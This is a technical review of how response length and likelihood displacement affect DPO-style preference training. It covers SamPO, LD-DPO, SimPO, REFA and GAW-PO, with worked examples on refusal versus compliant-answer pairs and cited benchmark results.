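In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue set, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization set. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, so training had amplified a small length difference.

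"Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" keeps DPO's summed log-probabilities and adds $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ to the margin, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. This gives more gradient weight to pairs whose preferred response is shorter and less to pairs whose preferred response is longer. When average answer length was matched to DPO's, win rates improved by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarization.

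This correction would be risky for training on refusals. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a value from the dialogue experiments, the 480-token gap in the example shifts the margin by 4.8. The initial coefficient would be 0.99 when the refusal is preferred and 0.008 when the answer is preferred. The model would learn from the harmful request but learn almost nothing from the example meant to reduce over-refusal.

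Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, ran the experiment closest to the refusal example. They selected two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. The preferred response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each subset and on the full dataset. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. The starting model scored 49.7.

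| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO on pairs with a shorter preferred response lowered the model's average score by 9 points. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 37% to 6%. SamPO, a correction to DPO, prevented nearly all of the damage but did not raise the average above its starting point.

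SamPO uses the same number of tokens from each response. For a 20-token refusal and a 500-token answer, it uses all of the refusal's tokens and a random 20 from the answer. On average, this gives a refusal token 25 times the weight of an answer token, the same ratio that dividing by length gives. The answer's opening token, which matters most for the decision to comply, is in the sample 4% of the time.

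The collapse more likely happened because DPO lowered the probability of a great deal of long, mostly competent text. Lu and colleagues instead attribute it to DPO underestimating the reward of short preferred responses, which they say leads to smaller updates. But a smaller margin gives a pair a larger coefficient, and slow learning would have left the score near 49.7. UltraFeedback contains mainly ordinary requests and nobody counted refusals, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with safety data.

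### LD-DPO

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO teaches a model to produce the preferred response when that response is the longer of the pair. In their account, when the rejected response is longer, the model learns to avoid it but doesn't necessarily learn to prefer the shorter one.

That conclusion agrees with the margin example, but their derivation is weaker. They differentiate the loss with respect to each whole response's probability and find a larger derivative for the less likely response, which is usually the longer one. But training changes parameters through log-probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size, so the asymmetry comes from the number of tokens.

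LD-DPO gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter response and a reduced weight $\alpha$ to the rest. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a 20-token refusal, the 500-token answer counts as 260 tokens. Lowering each of its tokens by 0.02 nats, before weighting, then moves the margin as far as raising each refusal token by 0.26 nats. This works better for refusals than dividing by length, because the opening tokens of both responses keep equal weight.

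On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LD-DPO won 44.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after a correction for length, while DPO won 40.2%. LD-DPO's answers averaged 308 tokens, compared with 393 for DPO. Reducing the weight of excess length only in preferred responses gave an average of 352 tokens, and doing so only in rejected responses gave 351, so excess length in each contributed about equally to DPO's longer answers.

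### Does normalization improve the model?

The ablation in *SimPO* strongly supports dividing by length. Removing the division lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. Without the division, the model produced long, repetitive text and learned poorly from pairs in which the preferred response was shorter.

SimPO has no reference model, which explains much of this. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a 20-token refusal totals −10 and a 500-token answer totals −250. The refusal is ahead by 240 nats before training starts, so if it is the preferred response, the loss on the pair is already close to zero. DPO avoids this problem because it measures how far each response's log-probability has moved from the reference model's, and that difference starts at zero for both responses. The ablation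 therefore shows that SimPO needs to divide by length, but not that DPO does.

Direct comparisons of DPO and SimPO have produced conflicting results. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from three studies. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the studies used different judging and training settings.

| Study | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, basic fine-tuning | 18.2% | 22.0% |
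| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu 2, 13B | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, basic fine-tuning | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.2% | 39.1% |

SimPO wins three of the six comparisons. It also differs from DPO in having a target margin and no reference model, so these scores don't isolate the effect of length normalization. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open models was built, gives a more direct comparison. The developers tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only the last improved on their starting checkpoint overall.

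### Brevity as a shortcut

Dividing by length can produce responses that are too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on dialogue data, its responses averaged 14.8 tokens, compared with 250 under DPO. In one case, the preferred response was "I'll give you the links" and the model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4, as judge, still preferred SimPO's responses to the starting model's 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time on summarization, where omissions are more obvious.

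*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average log-probability per token tends to rise with length, so shorter texts get lower scores. SimPO lowers the scores of rejected responses, and *REFA* argues that a model can achieve this by ending those responses early instead of learning what was wrong with them.

The argument has a gap, because the rejected responses in a fixed dataset don't get shorter during training. Making their tokens less likely raises the probability of alternatives, including the end-of-response token, so the effect is possible but indirect. It may be stronger when developers repeatedly collect new pairs from the model as it learns.

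REFA's remedy is to penalize early endings. For each response of $T$ tokens, it adds

$$\lambda\, P_\theta(\text{end at } T)\,\max(0,\; T_\text{target} - T)$$

to the loss, where $T_\text{target}$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. The penalty applies to preferred responses too. In the running example, it would multiply the refusal's probability of ending after 20 tokens by 480, while the compliant answer would incur no penalty. A model trained this way might pad its refusals, or continue past the refusal into content it should have withheld. A developer with short preferred responses would need to set the target separately for each type of behaviour.

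### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent results do not show a consistent benefit from dividing by length. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with length-normalized DPO on the original AlpacaEval benchmark, with and without an extra regularization term.

| Starting model | DPO | Length-normalized | Length-normalized, with regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
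| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 91.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 79.6% | 78.4% | 81.2% |

Without the extra term, length normalization slightly lowered the win rate for all three models. This benchmark doesn't correct for length, so it may favour DPO if DPO's answers were longer.

Other recent methods change the weights of individual tokens instead of whole responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) weights tokens using attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each part of a text. Adding length normalization to this method significantly lowered its scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. According to the paper, dividing by length acts like a smaller $\beta$. In the refusal example, if $\beta$ stayed at 0.1 after the division, the two average log-probabilities would have to move 10 nats further apart to bring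 the margin to 1. The coefficient would stay near 0.5, and training would keep moving the model away from the reference. Any comparison of the two losses therefore depends on how well the researchers tuned $\beta$ for each.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens that resemble good behaviour. For each rejected token, it computes the direction in parameter space that would make the token more likely, then compares it with the direction for the preferred response in the same pair and with the average direction over all preferred responses in the dataset. The closer the match, the smaller the token's weight. The comparison with the whole dataset seems especially useful for refusals, since a 20-token refusal has little in common with the competent prose in a 500-token answer.

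A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on about 209,000 preference pairs scored an average of 42.0 with GAW-PO, 41.0 with DPO and 40.6 with SimPO. The averages cover three runs on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Two of the benchmarks accounted for nearly three-quarters of GAW-PO's gain over DPO. Random or uniform token weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit depended on which tokens had a lower weight.

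DPO and GAW-PO differed most clearly at a very small $\beta$ of 0.002, where DPO lost almost all of its performance while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8. This supports the idea that penalizing good text in rejected responses causes much of the performance loss when training is aggressive.

GAW-PO does not remove the length imbalance. Its formula keeps every rejected weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so a 500-token compliant answer still counts as 134 to 366 tokens, compared with a 20-token refusal. None of the benchmarks measured refusals.

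### Likelihood displacement

A preferred response can also become less likely during training, even while the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability drops more. The lost probability shifts to other responses.

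Preference training can make the preferred response less likely even when both responses are one token long. Razin and colleagues showed this by training models on a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

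Their explanation is that similar responses have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No". The rest of the update points along the difference between the two words. Tokens that align with that difference gain probability, and they can mean the opposite of the preferred response.

#### Effects on refusals

Razin and colleagues also tested this on refusals, which the length experiments above did not measure. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and had each model generate two responses to each prompt before training. They labeled refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. Although this training favored refusals, both models refused the training prompts less often after DPO. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct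 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs alone lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers. A pair of refusals doesn't train the model to prefer refusing over complying, and lowering the probability of one refusal can also lower the probability of the other. Dividing by length would change little if the two refusals were about equally long.

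To find the harmful pairs, the researchers used a score based on the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. On UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores.

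Length affects this score because almost all inner products between embeddings are positive. If every inner product had the same value $c$, a pair with a preferred 20-token refusal and a rejected 500-token answer would score $9{,}600c$, and the same pair with the preference reversed would score $-240{,}000c$. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered the safety data with a length-normalized version. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.

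*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also treats length exploitation and likelihood displacement as separate failures. It attributes displacement to the limits of offline data, which is collected before training. That can't be the whole explanation, since the refusal pairs came from the model itself and displacement also occurred with a single prompt.

#### How length can make displacement worse

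Displacement can be larger when the rejected answer is much longer than the preferred one. For example, if the log-probability of each token falls by 0.02 nats in a rejected 500-token answer and by 0.25 nats in a preferred 20-token refusal, the refusal becomes about 150 times less likely. The DPO margin at $\beta = 0.1$ still rises to 0.5, so the loss falls. With length-normalized DPO at $\beta = 5$, the margin would drop to −1.15 and the loss would rise.

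In training against over-refusal, length normalization can increase the margin even when the preferred answer becomes much less likely. If each token of a preferred 500-token answer falls by 0.25 nats and each token of a rejected 20-token refusal falls by 0.5, the normalized margin rises to 1.25, although the answer loses 125 nats in total. The same change would give a margin of −11.5 under ordinary DPO. Dividing by length therefore makes this kind of drop less likely for short preferred responses but more likely for long ones.

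Logging only the margin hides these differences. A developer can record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately for each type of behaviour, along with the refusal rate. If preferred refusals stay about as likely while long rejected answers become less likely, length is a plausible cause. If the preferred refusals lose probability, the developer should look for pairs whose two responses are too similar. The developer still needs the refusal rate in that case, because the lost probability may have gone to refusals with different wording.
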